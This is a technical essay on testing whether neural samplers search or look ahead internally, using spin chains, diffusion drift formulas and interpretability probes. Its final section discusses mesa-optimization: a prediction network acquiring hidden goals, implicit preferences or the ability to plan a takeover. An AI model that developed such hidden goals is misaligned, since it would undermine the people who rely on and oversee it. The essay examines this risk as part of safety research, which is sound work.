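The row of 17 spins shows how a network could add up every completion with very little computation. The sampler is choosing spin 1, and 16 spins are left after it, so each first step has $2^{16}=65{,}536$ completions. Let $J_i$ be the coupling between spins $i-1$ and $i$. The link between them is a 2×2 matrix with one row for each value of spin $i-1$ and one column for each value of spin $i$:

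$$M_i=\begin{pmatrix}e^{(J_i+h_i)/T}&e^{(-J_i-h_i)/T}\\ e^{(-J_i+h_i)/T}&e^{(J_i-h_i)/T}\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying two neighbouring matrices adds up the possibilities for the spin between them. With a coupling of 1, no field and a temperature of 0.5, each matrix has 7.39 on the diagonal and 0.14 elsewhere. The product of two has 54.6 on the diagonal and 2.0 elsewhere. The 2.0 is the combined weight of the two ways to get from +1 to −1 in two links, since the middle spin can be either +1 or −1. The flows after the two possible first steps are the row sums of the full product,

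$$M_2M_3M_4\cdots M_{17},$$

apart from a factor for the field on spin 1 itself.

One way for the network to compute this product is to start at the far end and add up the possibilities for spin 17, then for spin 16, and so on. This takes 16 steps in sequence, and a row twice as long would take twice as many.

The other way works because the grouping of the multiplications doesn't matter. In the first round, the network multiplies neighbouring matrices in pairs, which turns 16 matrices into 8. The next rounds leave 4, then 2, then 1. A row twice as long needs only one more round.

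Suppose each token starts with the matrix that links its spin to the next one, and each layer performs one step or round. To follow the calculation, the experimenter changes the field on spin 17 and, among the tokens whose activations have changed, finds the one nearest to spin 1.

| After layer | Nearest token affected, working from the far end | Nearest token affected, combining in pairs | Links combined at spin 1's token, in pairs |
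|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 15 | 2 |
| 2 | 15 | 13 | 4 |
| 3 | 14 | 9 | 8 |
| 4 | 13 | 1 | 16 |
| 16 | 1 | – | – |

Combining in pairs takes 15 matrix products, or 120 scalar multiplications. None of the numbers computed corresponds to a single one of the 65,536 completions. After the third round, for example, the matrix at spin 1's token describes how spin 1 affects spin 9, already summed over all values of spins 2 to 8. A probe for a complete configuration should therefore find nothing, even though the sampler accounts for every completion exactly.

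The last round does keep separate totals for spin 9 being +1 and −1 before adding them. By the earlier definition, this is an exhaustive search over two groups of 32,768 completions.

The two calculations also predict different results for samplers trained with different numbers of layers. Samplers with two, three and four layers should respond correctly to fields up to 4, 8 and 16 links away if they combine links in pairs, but only 2, 3 and 4 links away if each layer adds one link.

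The computation stays this small because the spins form a row. When every pair of spins has a coupling, as in the 16-spin target used for most of the tests, the total over spins 9 to 16 depends on all eight earlier spins. The matrix then needs 256 rows instead of two, and that number doubles with every two spins added. A wide network could still handle this for 16 spins, but on larger targets it would have to approximate or consider only some configurations. The row of spins is therefore useful for checking that the tests can recognize dynamic programming, while fully coupled targets are better for looking for selective search.

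### What trained transformers do with long products

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) ran a test of this kind on a closely related problem. They trained language models to track the order of three or five objects through up to 100 reshufflings. Each reshuffling is a permutation, which a matrix can represent, so the final order is again a long product of matrices.

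In one study, researchers worked out what pattern each of several algorithms would produce across a model's layers before they examined any model. They then ran each model on a sequence with its first reshuffling altered, restored the original activations for the first part of the sequence at one layer, and checked whether the original answer came back. If a model works through the sequence one step per layer, the opening part that can be restored without bringing back the original answer should grow by one token per layer. If the model combines neighbours in pairs, that part should double with each layer.

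The models showed the doubling pattern, and the probe results matched the patching results. Li and colleagues found no evidence of step-by-step simulation. However, some of the models first computed, in their early layers, whether the final order was an even or odd number of swaps away from the starting order. This shortcut rules out half of the possible answers, and the models then computed the rest of the answer by combining neighbours. The order of the training examples alone could determine whether a model learned this shortcut. Models without it generally did better on sequences longer than those in training.

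A spin sampler could take a similar shortcut. If all couplings are +1 or −1 and only the last spin has a field, which way that field pushes spin 1 depends on whether the number of negative couplings is even or odd. Liu and colleagues show that a single transformer layer can compute this parity. The strength of the push is the same in every such target, so the network could store it. The shortcut is not enough when coupling strengths are random and every spin has a field.

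Li and colleagues warn that their patterns are necessary for each algorithm but don't prove that a network uses it. A sampler with the doubling pattern might still compute something cruder than the matrix product. To check, the experimenter can train probes for the entries of the partial products, patch those entries, and test whether the first step changes by exactly the predicted amount.

It is also uncertain whether ordinary sampler training would find the pairwise method. In *Simulating Weighted Automata over Sequences and Trees with Transformers*, Rizvi, Lizaire and colleagues (2024) studied machines that assign a matrix to each symbol and score a string by multiplying the matrices. The flow along a row of spins has this form if the couplings and fields take only a few values. They prove that a transformer can approximate any such machine to any desired accuracy with a number of layers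 proportional to the logarithm of the string's length.

In experiments, transformers learned to reproduce a machine that counts the zeros in a string. The error fell as layers were added and levelled off near the predicted number, which was 4, 5 and 6 layers for strings of length 16, 32 and 64. This is limited evidence that the transformers combined results in pairs, since one attention layer can in principle count symbols without doing so. On ten more complicated machines, with strings of length 64, transformers reached the target accuracy for six machines with two to eight layers, but failed for the other four even with ten. These transformers also had an easier task than a sampler, because training gave them the correct intermediate result after every symbol.

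### A search read from the weights

The most detailed account of a search inside a trained network concerns Sokoban. Taufeeque and colleagues studied a network with the same architecture as the one Bush and colleagues had probed, but read most of the algorithm directly from its weights. The network has 96 channels, each with one number for every square of the board. In 59 of these, which they call path channels, the numbers represent future moves. A high value in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box to the right when the box reaches that square. Some path channels mostly cover the next ten moves, and others, the long-term channels, cover later ones. When two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, the second push stays in a long-term channel until the agent has made the first.

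The weights that process the picture of the board start plans by activating a few squares next to the boxes and targets. Other weights, the plan extension kernels, then copy the activation to the next square, forward from boxes and backward from targets. The kernels that extend a route around corners are weaker, so a route goes straight until something blocks it. These weights represent where each push would move a box, which makes them part of a learned model of the game.

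Walls and targets add negative values that stop a route from extending. If a route runs into a wall, the negative value travels back along it through the same kernels and erases the last few moves, so another route can develop. When two routes compete, the channels for different directions at the same square inhibit one another until only the stronger one remains.

Taufeeque and colleagues supported this account with several interventions:

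| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Erase what all 59 path channels carry over from the previous step | share of levels solved falls by 57.6% |
| Erase what 37 randomly chosen path channels carry over | falls by 41.3% |
| Erase what the 37 other channels carry over | falls by 10.5% |
| Rewrite the box-movement channels to call for a different move | agent makes that move in 86.3% of cases |
| Rewrite the agent-movement channels in the same way | 53.2% |
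| Make negative values at obstacles positive | neighbouring part of the plan survives in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones |

Editing the agent-movement channels worked much better than editing along the directions found by probes, which succeeded in only 20.7 per cent of cases. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also weighted channels that merely correlate with the plan. In one level with two equally good routes, removing the inhibition between the "down" and "right" channels left both routes active. An automated search found similar path channels and extension kernels in four other training runs, and the inhibition appeared in most of them.

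The network thus holds several candidate routes at once and revises them. The evidence that it assigns each route a value is more mixed. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the activations to a value function, but the activations don't reflect the small penalty the agent received for every move in training. In one test, they gave the network two partly completed routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of completion. The network chose the longer route. When that route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter one. So a short route is normally chosen because it is completed first.

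The agent sometimes moves one box, then another, then returns to the first, and Taufeeque and colleagues cannot say how it decides when to switch. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle can change the chosen plan for no apparent reason. Taufeeque and colleagues also could not interpret 21 of the channels, and they caution that transformers and other architectures may learn a different algorithm.

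A sampler should not discard its weaker continuations, so an experimenter who finds several candidates in its activations should look for weights that add the candidates' values together, not for inhibition. Reading those weights directly, as Taufeeque and colleagues did, would also help because they apply to every input, while a patching result applies only to the targets tested.

### Trying the tests on networks with known mechanisms

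Before drawing conclusions about an unfamiliar sampler, the experimenter should run the same tests on networks whose mechanism is at least partly known. One easy case is a network that combines links in pairs, which the experimenter can make by training a sampler on rows of spins with an extra loss that makes each layer output the partial products it should hold. The tests should then detect dynamic programming and no selective search.

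The two-layer transformer in *Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) could serve as a positive case for lookahead. Before it writes an answer, it feeds its own activations back into its input several times, creating a series of extra positions. The first extra position is trained to predict the next symbol, the second the symbol after that, and so on. The positions can exchange information, so later ones can change the prediction for the next symbol. Noci and colleagues compared this model with one trained in the ordinary way and with a version that had the same number of blank "pause" positions.

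| Task | Ordinary training | Pause positions | Latent lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Sudoku | 78.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% |
| 9×9 Sudoku | 12.5% | 12.5% | 35.5% |
| Finding which node a graph path reaches | 80.5% | 82.5% | 91.8% |
| Mazes | 18.5% | 19.5% | 21.5% |

Extra computation accounts for part of the gain on the small Sudoku, but probably not all of it. An ordinary transformer with 32 layers solved only 80 per cent of these puzzles. Repeating the computation without training the intermediate positions on future symbols also helped less than the full method. When Noci and colleagues converted the extra positions into probabilities, the prediction for the first symbol became more definite over successive steps, while some positions still had their probability split between several symbols.

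Probes and patching should detect the future symbols in this model. The layer-by-layer predictions don't apply, because its lookahead takes place over several passes. We also don't know that it searches, since a position divided between two symbols may reflect uncertainty without any comparison of complete solutions. Noci and colleagues got mixed results when they added the method to pretrained language models, so a model trained from scratch would be the better calibration case.

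A second model shows how a test could go wrong. In *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention*, Du, Mei and Eisner (2023) built a transformer that attends to sampled continuations before it chooses each symbol. An ordinary model generates five continuations at each step, each five symbols long. One of their tasks closely resembles sampling from a rugged target. They generated 50 random logical formulas, each with 15 variables and 64 clauses, and trained a separate model for each one. The probability of an assignment falls with the number of clauses it violates. Each formula has few enough assignments to enumerate, so the hardness results for long formulas don't prevent a network from doing well.

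A lookahead layer lets a model examine possible continuations. Adding one to a three-layer model lowered the average loss from 0.489 to 0.476, the same as adding two ordinary layers. But when Du and colleagues replaced the continuations with almost random ones, performance hardly suffered on the formulas or on a task about filling in missing letters. They suggest that the model may have used the extra positions for more computation rather than to look ahead. Performance dropped quickly only on the third task, which was to produce inflected forms of words, such as "running".

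A probe would easily find future symbols in the formula model because the designers put them in the input, but the model's output hardly depends on which symbols they are. Any procedure that classifies this model as looking ahead is too lenient. The inflection model is a useful contrast because it has the same architecture, but its output does depend on the continuations. The experimenter can run both models through the tests without knowing which is which. The formula result is also a reason to be cautious about tests that vary the number of layers or repetitions.

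A sampler trained on one small target is a good negative case because it can store that target's step probabilities in its weights. Another is a sampler with a single attention layer. Its tokens exchange information only once, so the token for spin 12 cannot first compute something about spin 12 from the other spins and then pass the result to spin 1. This sampler can still be accurate on simple targets, such as rows where only the signs of the couplings vary and only the last spin has a field. The experimenter should include those targets, because a negative case that fails the accuracy checks would not show whether the tests give the right result for an accurate sampler that does not look ahead.

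## Adapting the tests to diffusion samplers

A sampler that sets spins one at a time sets each one at a known step, so an experimenter can look for a representation of spin 12 before that step. A diffusion sampler moves every coordinate at every step, and no single step determines the point's final position, so the experimenter can instead look for a representation of the region where the point will finish. An exact formula links the ideal drift to that end point. The formula gives precise predictions to test, but it also makes it easy to mistake the network's ordinary output for foresight.

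### The forecast inside the drift

In the main experiments of Sendera and colleagues, the point starts at 0, and the backward policy is a Brownian bridge, a random path with both ends fixed. With noise of strength 1, the ideal sampler is then a Brownian motion conditioned to have the target distribution at time 1, known as a Föllmer process. *Spectral monotonicity under Gaussian convolution* (2021) gives its position at time $t$ as $X_t=tX_1+B_t$, a shrunken, noisy copy of the end point $X_1$, where $B_t$ is a Brownian bridge with variance $t(1-t)$.

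The ideal drift depends on the best guess of the end point from that copy. *Variational Optimality of Föllmer Processes in Generative Diffusions* (2026) derives it as a conditional expectation, which in this setting is

$$u^*(x,t)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[X_1\mid X_t=x]-x}{1-t}.$$

This is the velocity that would take the point from $x$ to its average end point in the time left. The formulas for samplers that reverse a different noising process have other coefficients but also include the average end point.

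For a target with only two points, +2 and −2, weighted $w_+$ and $w_-$, the odds of ending at +2 rather than −2 are $\frac{w_+}{w_-}\exp\frac{4x}{1-t}$, which gives the following values.

| Weights of +2 and −2 | Position | Time | Probability of ending at +2 | Expected end point | Ideal drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 1.93 | 2.86 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 1.60 | 3.20 |

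A probe trained to read the expected end point from the activations would score very well on any accurate sampler, because the expected end point equals $x+(1-t)u^*$ and so follows from the sampler's output. With equal weights on the two points, it is $2\tanh\frac{2x}{1-t}$, and a network could fit that curve without representing either point.

Predicting the sampler's later drift doesn't help either. *Connections between the Föllmer process and the denoising diffusion probabilistic model* (2026) states that the drift is a martingale, which means its expected value at any later time equals its present value. A probe for the average drift at time 0.9 would therefore only recover the network's current drift.

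### Different futures with the same drift

A more informative probe would predict the probability of each possible end region, or the spread of the end points, on targets where the average is the same. The next table gives two such targets for the position $x=0$ at time 0.5.

| | First target | Second target |
|---|---|---|
| Points and weights | +2 (0.900), −2 (0.100) | +2 (0.967), 0 (0.033) |
| Probability of ending at +2 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
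| Probability of ending at the other point | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Expected end point | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Standard deviation of the end point | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Ideal drift | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The second target's weights look lopsided because a position of 0 halfway through is much stronger evidence for an end point of 0 than for +2. As with the matched spin targets, a probe that distinguishes the two targets has detected information that the current output doesn't contain.

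The spread is still not conclusive evidence, because it affects the drift at neighbouring positions. *On the Posterior Distribution in Denoising* (Manor and Michaeli, 2023) relates the derivatives of a denoiser's average answer to the spread and higher moments of its possible answers. Here, the rate at which the expected end point changes with $x$ is the variance of the end point divided by $1-t$. The slope of the drift at $x=0$ is therefore 3.76 under the first target and 0.56 under the second. A network that fits the drift well must get these slopes right, and if an activation reflects the local slope, a probe could read the spread from it even if nothing in the network represented the point at −2.

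The same relation gives a behavioural test in several dimensions. Consider two targets in which each of two coordinates ends at +2 or −2 with equal probability. The coordinates always agree in one target and always disagree in the other. At the origin, both targets have zero drift and the same spread in each coordinate. Moving the second coordinate to 0.5 at time 0.5 should give the first coordinate a drift of +3.86 if they agree and −3.86 if they disagree. An experimenter can measure this response without inspecting the network's internals. The full table of such responses is called the Jacobian, and *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians* (2026) relates it to the covariance of the possible clean signals. An ideal denoiser's Jacobian must be symmetric and have no negative eigenvalues, so checking these properties also tests accuracy.

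The spin targets can be adapted by placing an end point at every corner of a cube, with each coordinate at +2 or −2, and giving each corner the reward of the matching spin configuration. The position then acts as an extra field of $2Tx_i/(1-t)$ on spin $i$, and summing over the corners with these altered fields gives the exact drift. The drift gives the probability that each spin ends as +1, but not the probability that spins 1 and 12 end with the same sign, so that joint probability is a good quantity to probe for. For any couplings, one set of fields produces a chosen average for every spin, so an experimenter can make targets with identical drifts and different joint probabilities. The fields then carry information about the couplings, which is another reason to use the raw-input probe.

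A real diffusion sampler needs a density, so each corner should become a narrow Gaussian. Eight coordinates give 256 corners, few enough to sum over at every density evaluation.

We can also predict the exact effect of patching here. Suppose an activation encodes the odds of +2 over −2 in the first target, which are 9 at the chosen position. Replacing that activation with its value from a run with equal weights, where the odds are 1, should reduce the drift from 3.2 to 0.

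### When the gradient does part of the work

Many diffusion samplers receive help that would undermine a claim of internal lookahead. In the Langevin parametrization, the drift is

$$u_\theta(x,t)=\mathrm{NN}_1(x,t)+\mathrm{NN}_2(t)\,\nabla\log R(x),$$

where $\mathrm{NN}_1$ and $\mathrm{NN}_2$ are networks that output a vector and a single number. The gradient $\nabla\log R(x)$ points in the direction in which the log density rises fastest. A program outside the networks computes it afresh at every step. The name comes from Langevin dynamics, a Monte Carlo method that follows this gradient and adds noise.

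The gradient describes the target only at the current position, so early on it can be a very poor guide to where the sample should end up. Suppose the two points become Gaussians with standard deviation 0.5 and weights 0.9 and 0.1. At $x=-0.3$ and $t=0.1$, the gradient is −5.7, because the density nearby rises toward the small mode at −2. The ideal drift is +1.2, because the sample still has plenty of time to reach the large mode. If $\mathrm{NN}_2$ equals 1, $\mathrm{NN}_1$ has to contribute +6.9. A network that makes this correction might be looking ahead, or it might have learned the correction directly.

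As $t$ approaches 1, by contrast, the ideal drift approaches $\nabla\log R(x)+x$, so the outside program supplies nearly all of it. The sampler also queries the target at every position it passes through, 100 times in the experiments of Sendera and colleagues. Some of what looks like a search for modes may take place in this loop, outside any single forward pass. If the network also takes the gradient as an input, its activations may contain a direct copy of it.

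The obvious remedy, removing the gradient and retraining, makes most samplers fail. *No Trick, No Treat* (He, Du and colleagues, 2025) measured this with the denoising diffusion sampler on a two-dimensional mixture of 40 Gaussians. The training objectives were trajectory balance and two related ones, the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence and the log-variance loss. The scores are maximum mean discrepancies, which measure the distance between the sampler's output and true samples, so lower is better.

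| What the sampler receives | Reverse KL | Log-variance | Trajectory balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, time and gradient | 0.074 | 0.064 | 0.054 |
| Position and time only | 1.497 | 1.938 | 4.413 |
| Position, time and the value of the log density | 4.260 | 1.995 | 4.550 |
| Position and time only, after copying a sampler that used the gradient | 0.333 | 0.014 | 0.015 |

The samplers covered all 40 modes before training began, so poor exploration did not cause the failures. The value of the log density did not work as a substitute for its gradient, even though the network could in principle have used the value.

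The last row matters most for a test of lookahead. He and colleagues trained a new network, which took only position and time as input, to reproduce the outputs of a sampler that also used the gradient, and then trained this copy further. With two of the three objectives, the copy did better than the original sampler. A network can therefore sample this target well from position and time alone, but it is hard to find such a network through training. The gradient still guided the copy's training, but the copy does not use it in the forward pass.

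An experimenter should mainly test the copied network and compare it with the sampler that kept the gradient. It is also worth replacing that sampler's gradient at a single step with zero or with the gradient of another target. If the drift then loses its information about distant modes, that information came from outside the network.

### Which samplers are accurate enough to test

The comparison by Sendera and colleagues separates help during training from help during sampling, though its ranking of methods is now mostly of historical interest. Their fixed targets were a two-dimensional mixture with 25 modes, a 10-dimensional funnel, the 32-dimensional Manywell distribution and a 1,600-dimensional statistical model called a log-Gaussian Cox process. The methods differed negligibly on the funnel. The first two columns of the table give errors in the estimate of $\log Z$. The true value for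 the Cox process is unknown, so its column gives the estimate itself, where higher is better. The Manywell figures use a weighted estimate that emphasizes finding every mode more.

| Method | 25 modes, error | Manywell, weighted error | Cox process, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance (TB) | 1.18 | 2.67 | 336.7 |
| TB with extra noise in training | 0.56 | 2.68 | 346.1 |
| The same with the gradient | 0.21 | 1.06 | 452.8 |
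| The same with local search instead | 0.17 | 0.19 | 384.9 |
| The same with both | 0.19 | 0.07 | 471.1 |
| Path integral sampler | 1.77 | 2.69 | 381.1 |
| Path integral sampler with the gradient | 1.80 | 0.07 | 471.5 |

Local search takes some of the sampler's outputs, improves them with short Monte Carlo runs and stores the results for later training. It uses the gradient of the target only during training, so the forward pass receives no outside information. On the two smaller targets in the table, it helped at least as much as putting the gradient into the drift.

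Their fifth task is closer to what a test of lookahead needs, because one network had to sample from many targets. Given an image of a handwritten digit, the network had to sample the 20 hidden numbers from which a separate trained model could have generated it. Trajectory balance did poorly, with an estimated log-likelihood of −162.7, compared with −102.5 for the path integral sampler. Adding noise and local search to trajectory balance lowered its estimate to −245.8.

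Sendera and colleagues suspect that the network had trouble estimating a separate $\log Z$ for every image. The VarGrad objective avoids this estimate. For a perfect sampler, the logarithm of forward flow over target flow is the same on every trajectory for a given target, so VarGrad reduces the variance of this log ratio across a batch. VarGrad reached −102.5 by itself and −99.5 with extra noise and the gradient. If trajectory balance fails for a conditional spin sampler, VarGrad is worth trying with several trajectories for each target in the batch.

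Newer benchmarks use harder targets. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) includes mixtures with 40, 80 and 120 modes, and *On scalable and efficient training of diffusion samplers* (2025) includes a 128-dimensional Manywell. *Reinforced Sequential Monte Carlo for Amortised Sampling* (Choi, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful here because it reports one set of results in which no method had access to the gradient.

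They added a store of past samples and sequential Monte Carlo to trajectory balance. Training draws from the store in proportion to the samples' estimated importance under the target. Sequential Monte Carlo moves a population of partial samples forward together and can duplicate the promising ones. Both operate only in training. The scores are Sinkhorn distances, another measure of how far the samples are from the target, and are calculated from the network's samples alone.

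| Method, without gradients | 40 modes, 2 dimensions | 40 modes, 5 dimensions | Manywell, 32 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential Monte Carlo without a network | 41.2 | 1,788 | 29.1 |
| Trajectory balance | 607 | 3,110 | 29.6 |
| With stored samples | 6.5 | 2,814 | 23.0 |
| With sequential Monte Carlo | 40.0 | 331 | 21.9 |
| With both | 6.5 | 83 | 23.0 |

Every method that trained only on the sampler's own current trajectories collapsed onto some of the modes. With both additions, the network covered the two-dimensional mixture far better, so copying a sampler that uses the gradient is no longer the only way to train a network without the gradient. However, the upper and lower bounds on $\log Z$ for that network were 0.89 and −2.44, whereas a perfect sampler's bounds would be equal. A network this inaccurate could miss the exact predictions for reasons unrelated to lookahead.

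A good benchmark score is also weak evidence that the target requires lookahead. Manywell is a product of independent two-dimensional factors, so the ideal drift for each factor depends only on its own two coordinates, however many modes the whole target has. Apart from the digit images, the benchmarks described here use fixed targets, so a sampler can store their modes in its weights.

Training directly on the density may not be necessary. He and colleagues found that almost all neural samplers needed several orders of magnitude more evaluations of the target than a simple alternative, which trains a diffusion model on samples from parallel tempering. Parallel tempering is a Monte Carlo method that runs chains at several temperatures and exchanges their states. For the Gaussian corners, exact samples are easy to draw, so an experimenter could train a diffusion model on those to find out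 whether an architecture can represent the right drift. The experimenter would still need to repeat any positive finding in a network trained on the reward, since the two kinds of training could produce different mechanisms.

### Samplers that jump straight to the end

Some networks output a specific end point. In *Single-Step Consistent Diffusion Samplers*, Jutras-Dubé, Pynadath and Zhang (2025) trained a network to map any intermediate position and time directly to a final sample. An ordinary sampler takes random steps, so one position can lead to many end points and no such map exists. They therefore used the probability flow ODE, a deterministic path that gives the same distribution of positions at every time as the random sampler.

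The method has two versions. The distilled version learns from an existing diffusion sampler by giving the same end point for neighbouring positions on a path. The self-consistent version needs no teacher. It takes the step size as an extra input, learns small steps from the density, and learns larger ones by making each jump agree with two jumps of half the length. The table compares both versions with the 128-step sampler they are based on, again using Sinkhorn distances.

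| Sampler | Steps | 9 modes, 2 dimensions | 32 modes, 5 dimensions | 32 modes, 50 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sampler | 128 | 0.020 | 0.120 | 7.37 |
| Original sampler, forced into one step | 1 | 0.055 | 6.47 | 31.8 |
| Distilled version | 1 | 0.022 | 0.157 | 6.53 |
| Self-consistent version | 1 | 0.033 | 0.210 | 7.49 |

So one forward pass can hold enough information to choose a good end point, at least on these fixed targets. These networks could serve as a check on the probes, which should find the chosen mode in the later layers of a network whose task is to output it. The check would not show how the network arrived at its answer.

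The self-consistent version allows a closer comparison, since the same weights compute both small steps and long jumps. An experimenter could train a probe to read the final mode during long jumps, then apply it unchanged to small steps from the same positions. If the probe still worked, the small-step pass would contain the forecast in the same form. Shared circuits might produce the forecast there even if the small step didn't use it, so the experimenter would still have to patch the forecast to find out.

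A jump also gives only the endpoint of the deterministic path, while an ordinary sampler can reach different endpoints from the same position. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on +2 and −2, the deterministic path from $x=0$ at time 0.5 ends at +2. The noisy sampler ends there nine times out of ten, and its drift depends on both possible endpoints, but the jump returns only +2. If the target is too large to compute the endpoint probabilities exactly, the experimenter should estimate the probe's labels by running the ordinary sampler many times from the same position and counting where it finishes.

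### A diffusion model taken apart

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) explains much of the computation inside a small diffusion model, although the model was trained on example images rather than a reward. The letters A to W stood for the numbers 0 to 22. Given pictures of two letters, a one-layer transformer had to turn a patch of noise into a picture of their sum modulo 23. The training images covered 90 per cent of the possible pairs.

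When each number had a single picture, the network represented it by its position on several circles, as sines and cosines at four main frequencies. It then formed products such as $\cos(wa)\cos(wb)$ and combined them using the standard formula for $\cos(w(a+b))$. Kim and colleagues checked this along the directions in the activations associated with the correct answer. The formula accounted for 87 to 96 per cent of the variation in the network's values along those directions, depending on the frequency.

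Kim and colleagues next used 256 pictures for each letter, and the model needed an extra layer to learn the rule. It then got 94 per cent of unseen pairs right. During generation, the circular pattern was clearest at the start and gradually dissolved. In a run of 50 steps, they replaced the unfinished picture with a noisy picture of a wrong letter. The model could correct the mistake early on, but from step 20 onwards it only cleaned up the wrong letter. Across several number ranges and two sets of characters, the moment when the circular pattern collapsed fastest predicted when correction would fail, with an $R^2$ of 0.84.

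For samplers, this suggests probing the early steps separately, since an average over all steps could hide a computation the network finishes by the middle of the run. The intervention also transfers, but success means something different. Each sum has one right answer, so a good model should correct a wrong letter whenever it can. But a sampler placed at −0.5 at time 0.5, with equal weights on +2 and −2, should go on to −2 in 98 per cent of runs, so it would be an error if it kept returning to +2.

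The arithmetic circuit computes the answer from a formula without comparing the 23 candidates, so it is a direct calculation rather than a search. The network still forecasts the finished picture from the first step, because Kim and colleagues designed it to predict the clean image at every step. They leave open whether similar mechanisms occur beyond modular addition.

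## What internal search would imply about agency

If a sampler does search internally, researchers would next need to find out how it evaluates the candidates it compares. This matters most for Scientist AI, a proposed system that would answer questions about the world without pursuing goals of its own. Its central component would be a very large network for amortized inference. A search inside that network might only make its answers more accurate, or it might favour some answers for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

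### A network meant only to predict

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design in which a world model generates theories that explain the data and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. Each theory's weight is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it gives to the data. The prior halves with every extra bit needed to write the theory down.

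Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, but one takes three more bits to describe. The shorter theory gets 8/9 of the weight and the longer one 1/9. If the shorter theory implies that a drug is harmless and the longer one gives a 90 per cent chance of harm, the inference machine should put the probability of harm at 10 per cent, whereas a system that kept only the leading theory would put it at zero.

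In practice there are far too many theories to list, so neural networks would approximate both the weights and the average. GFlowNets suit the first task because a network can build a theory in steps, with the theory's unnormalized weight as the reward. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues also suggest using GFlowNets to propose experiments and write short explanations. They caution that researchers have tried these methods only on theories from narrow domains, with networks much smaller than the leading AI models.

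Bengio and Hu explain in *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML* why the inference machine has to be large. For example, the rules of Go are short, but playing well takes a large network.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a network, the Predictor, that estimates probabilities. It can answer directly or average over intermediate statements that a second component, the Explainer, proposes. People can read the Explainer's statements, so a search is most likely to go unnoticed if it happens inside the Predictor's forward pass.

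Whether such a search would make the Predictor an agent depends on what agency is. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson et al., 2026) describes agency as resting on three pillars, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions available to a system. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer some outcomes in the environment to others and to favour behaviour that leads to the preferred ones. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning. LawZero, which is developing Scientist AI, wants the system to have high intelligence, few affordances and no goals.

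On this account, internal search is a form of intelligence. It gives the system no new actions, and it involves goal-directedness only if the search favours some outcomes for reasons other than their probability. In an example from Fornasiere and colleagues, ordinary training on observed data gives a classifier no preference, but artificially doubling the weight on one class does.

To avoid creating preferences, they require training to be consequence-invariant, meaning that no update may depend on the consequences of using a prediction. The spin sampler meets this requirement because its reward is fixed before training. A molecule sampler would violate it if its developers kept whichever version had led to the most profitable drugs.

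### Where a goal could come from

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) makes the classic argument that a goal could arise anyway. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally for options that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it runs no search. A training algorithm is an optimizer, which the paper calls the base optimizer. The network it produces might be one too, in which case the paper calls it a mesa-optimizer. The usual analogy, as in LessWrong's *Mesa-Optimization*, is natural selection, which optimizes for reproductive fitness and produced humans, who are optimizers with aims of their own.

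The two objectives may differ. A sampler that searches selectively needs some rule for choosing which completions to examine and how to weight them. Training shapes this rule only through the sampler's outputs, so it cannot distinguish between two rules that give the same outputs on every training target. For example, suppose every training target resembles the three-bit target B, where strings with the same first digit have equal rewards. A network could then value each step by its best completion and still reach zero loss. On target A, 91 per cent of that network's samples would start with 1, instead of 75 per cent.

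Bengio, Cohen and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a hidden agent would develop in Scientist AI. A theory that encodes an agenda needs more bits, and ten extra bits reduce its prior by a factor of 1,024. The system also keeps no memory between queries, so it has nowhere to store a persistent goal. The network's computation is limited, so planning a takeover would make its predictions less accurate.

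These arguments are less convincing for a goal inside the inference network. The penalty for extra bits applies to the theories, not to the network's weights. The weights also persist between queries, so the same preference could reappear in every forward pass without any memory. The argument from limited computation is stronger, but it weakens if the network already searches to improve its predictions. The network would then have most of what it needs for planning, and ranking the candidates differently might take little extra computation.

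Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that training might introduce goals, even though it starts from a random network and aims at a neutral one. They also consider that the network could end up with "unstated implicit preferences", but expect the system's explicit reasoning to make such preferences harder to hide.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues address an inner optimizer directly. They call a Predictor dangerous if using it, even with a guardrail that blocks risky answers, would raise the chance of some specified harm above a threshold. Their main theorem has the form

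$$\Pr(\text{training produces a dangerous Predictor})\le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}.$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when possible Predictors are grouped by training loss, before training has favoured any of them. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If the share is one in a billion and the factor is 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

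They argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small because training never rewards those errors. This argument is meant to hold whether or not the errors come from an inner optimizer. However, evidence of internal search could change the estimates. If harm requires 20 errors, and each occurs independently with a probability of one in ten, the chance of all 20 is $10^{-20}$. But if the network ranks candidates with the same circuit for every query, one change to that circuit could produce all 20 errors together. The theorem would still hold, but at least one of its two factors could be much larger than it would be if the errors were independent.

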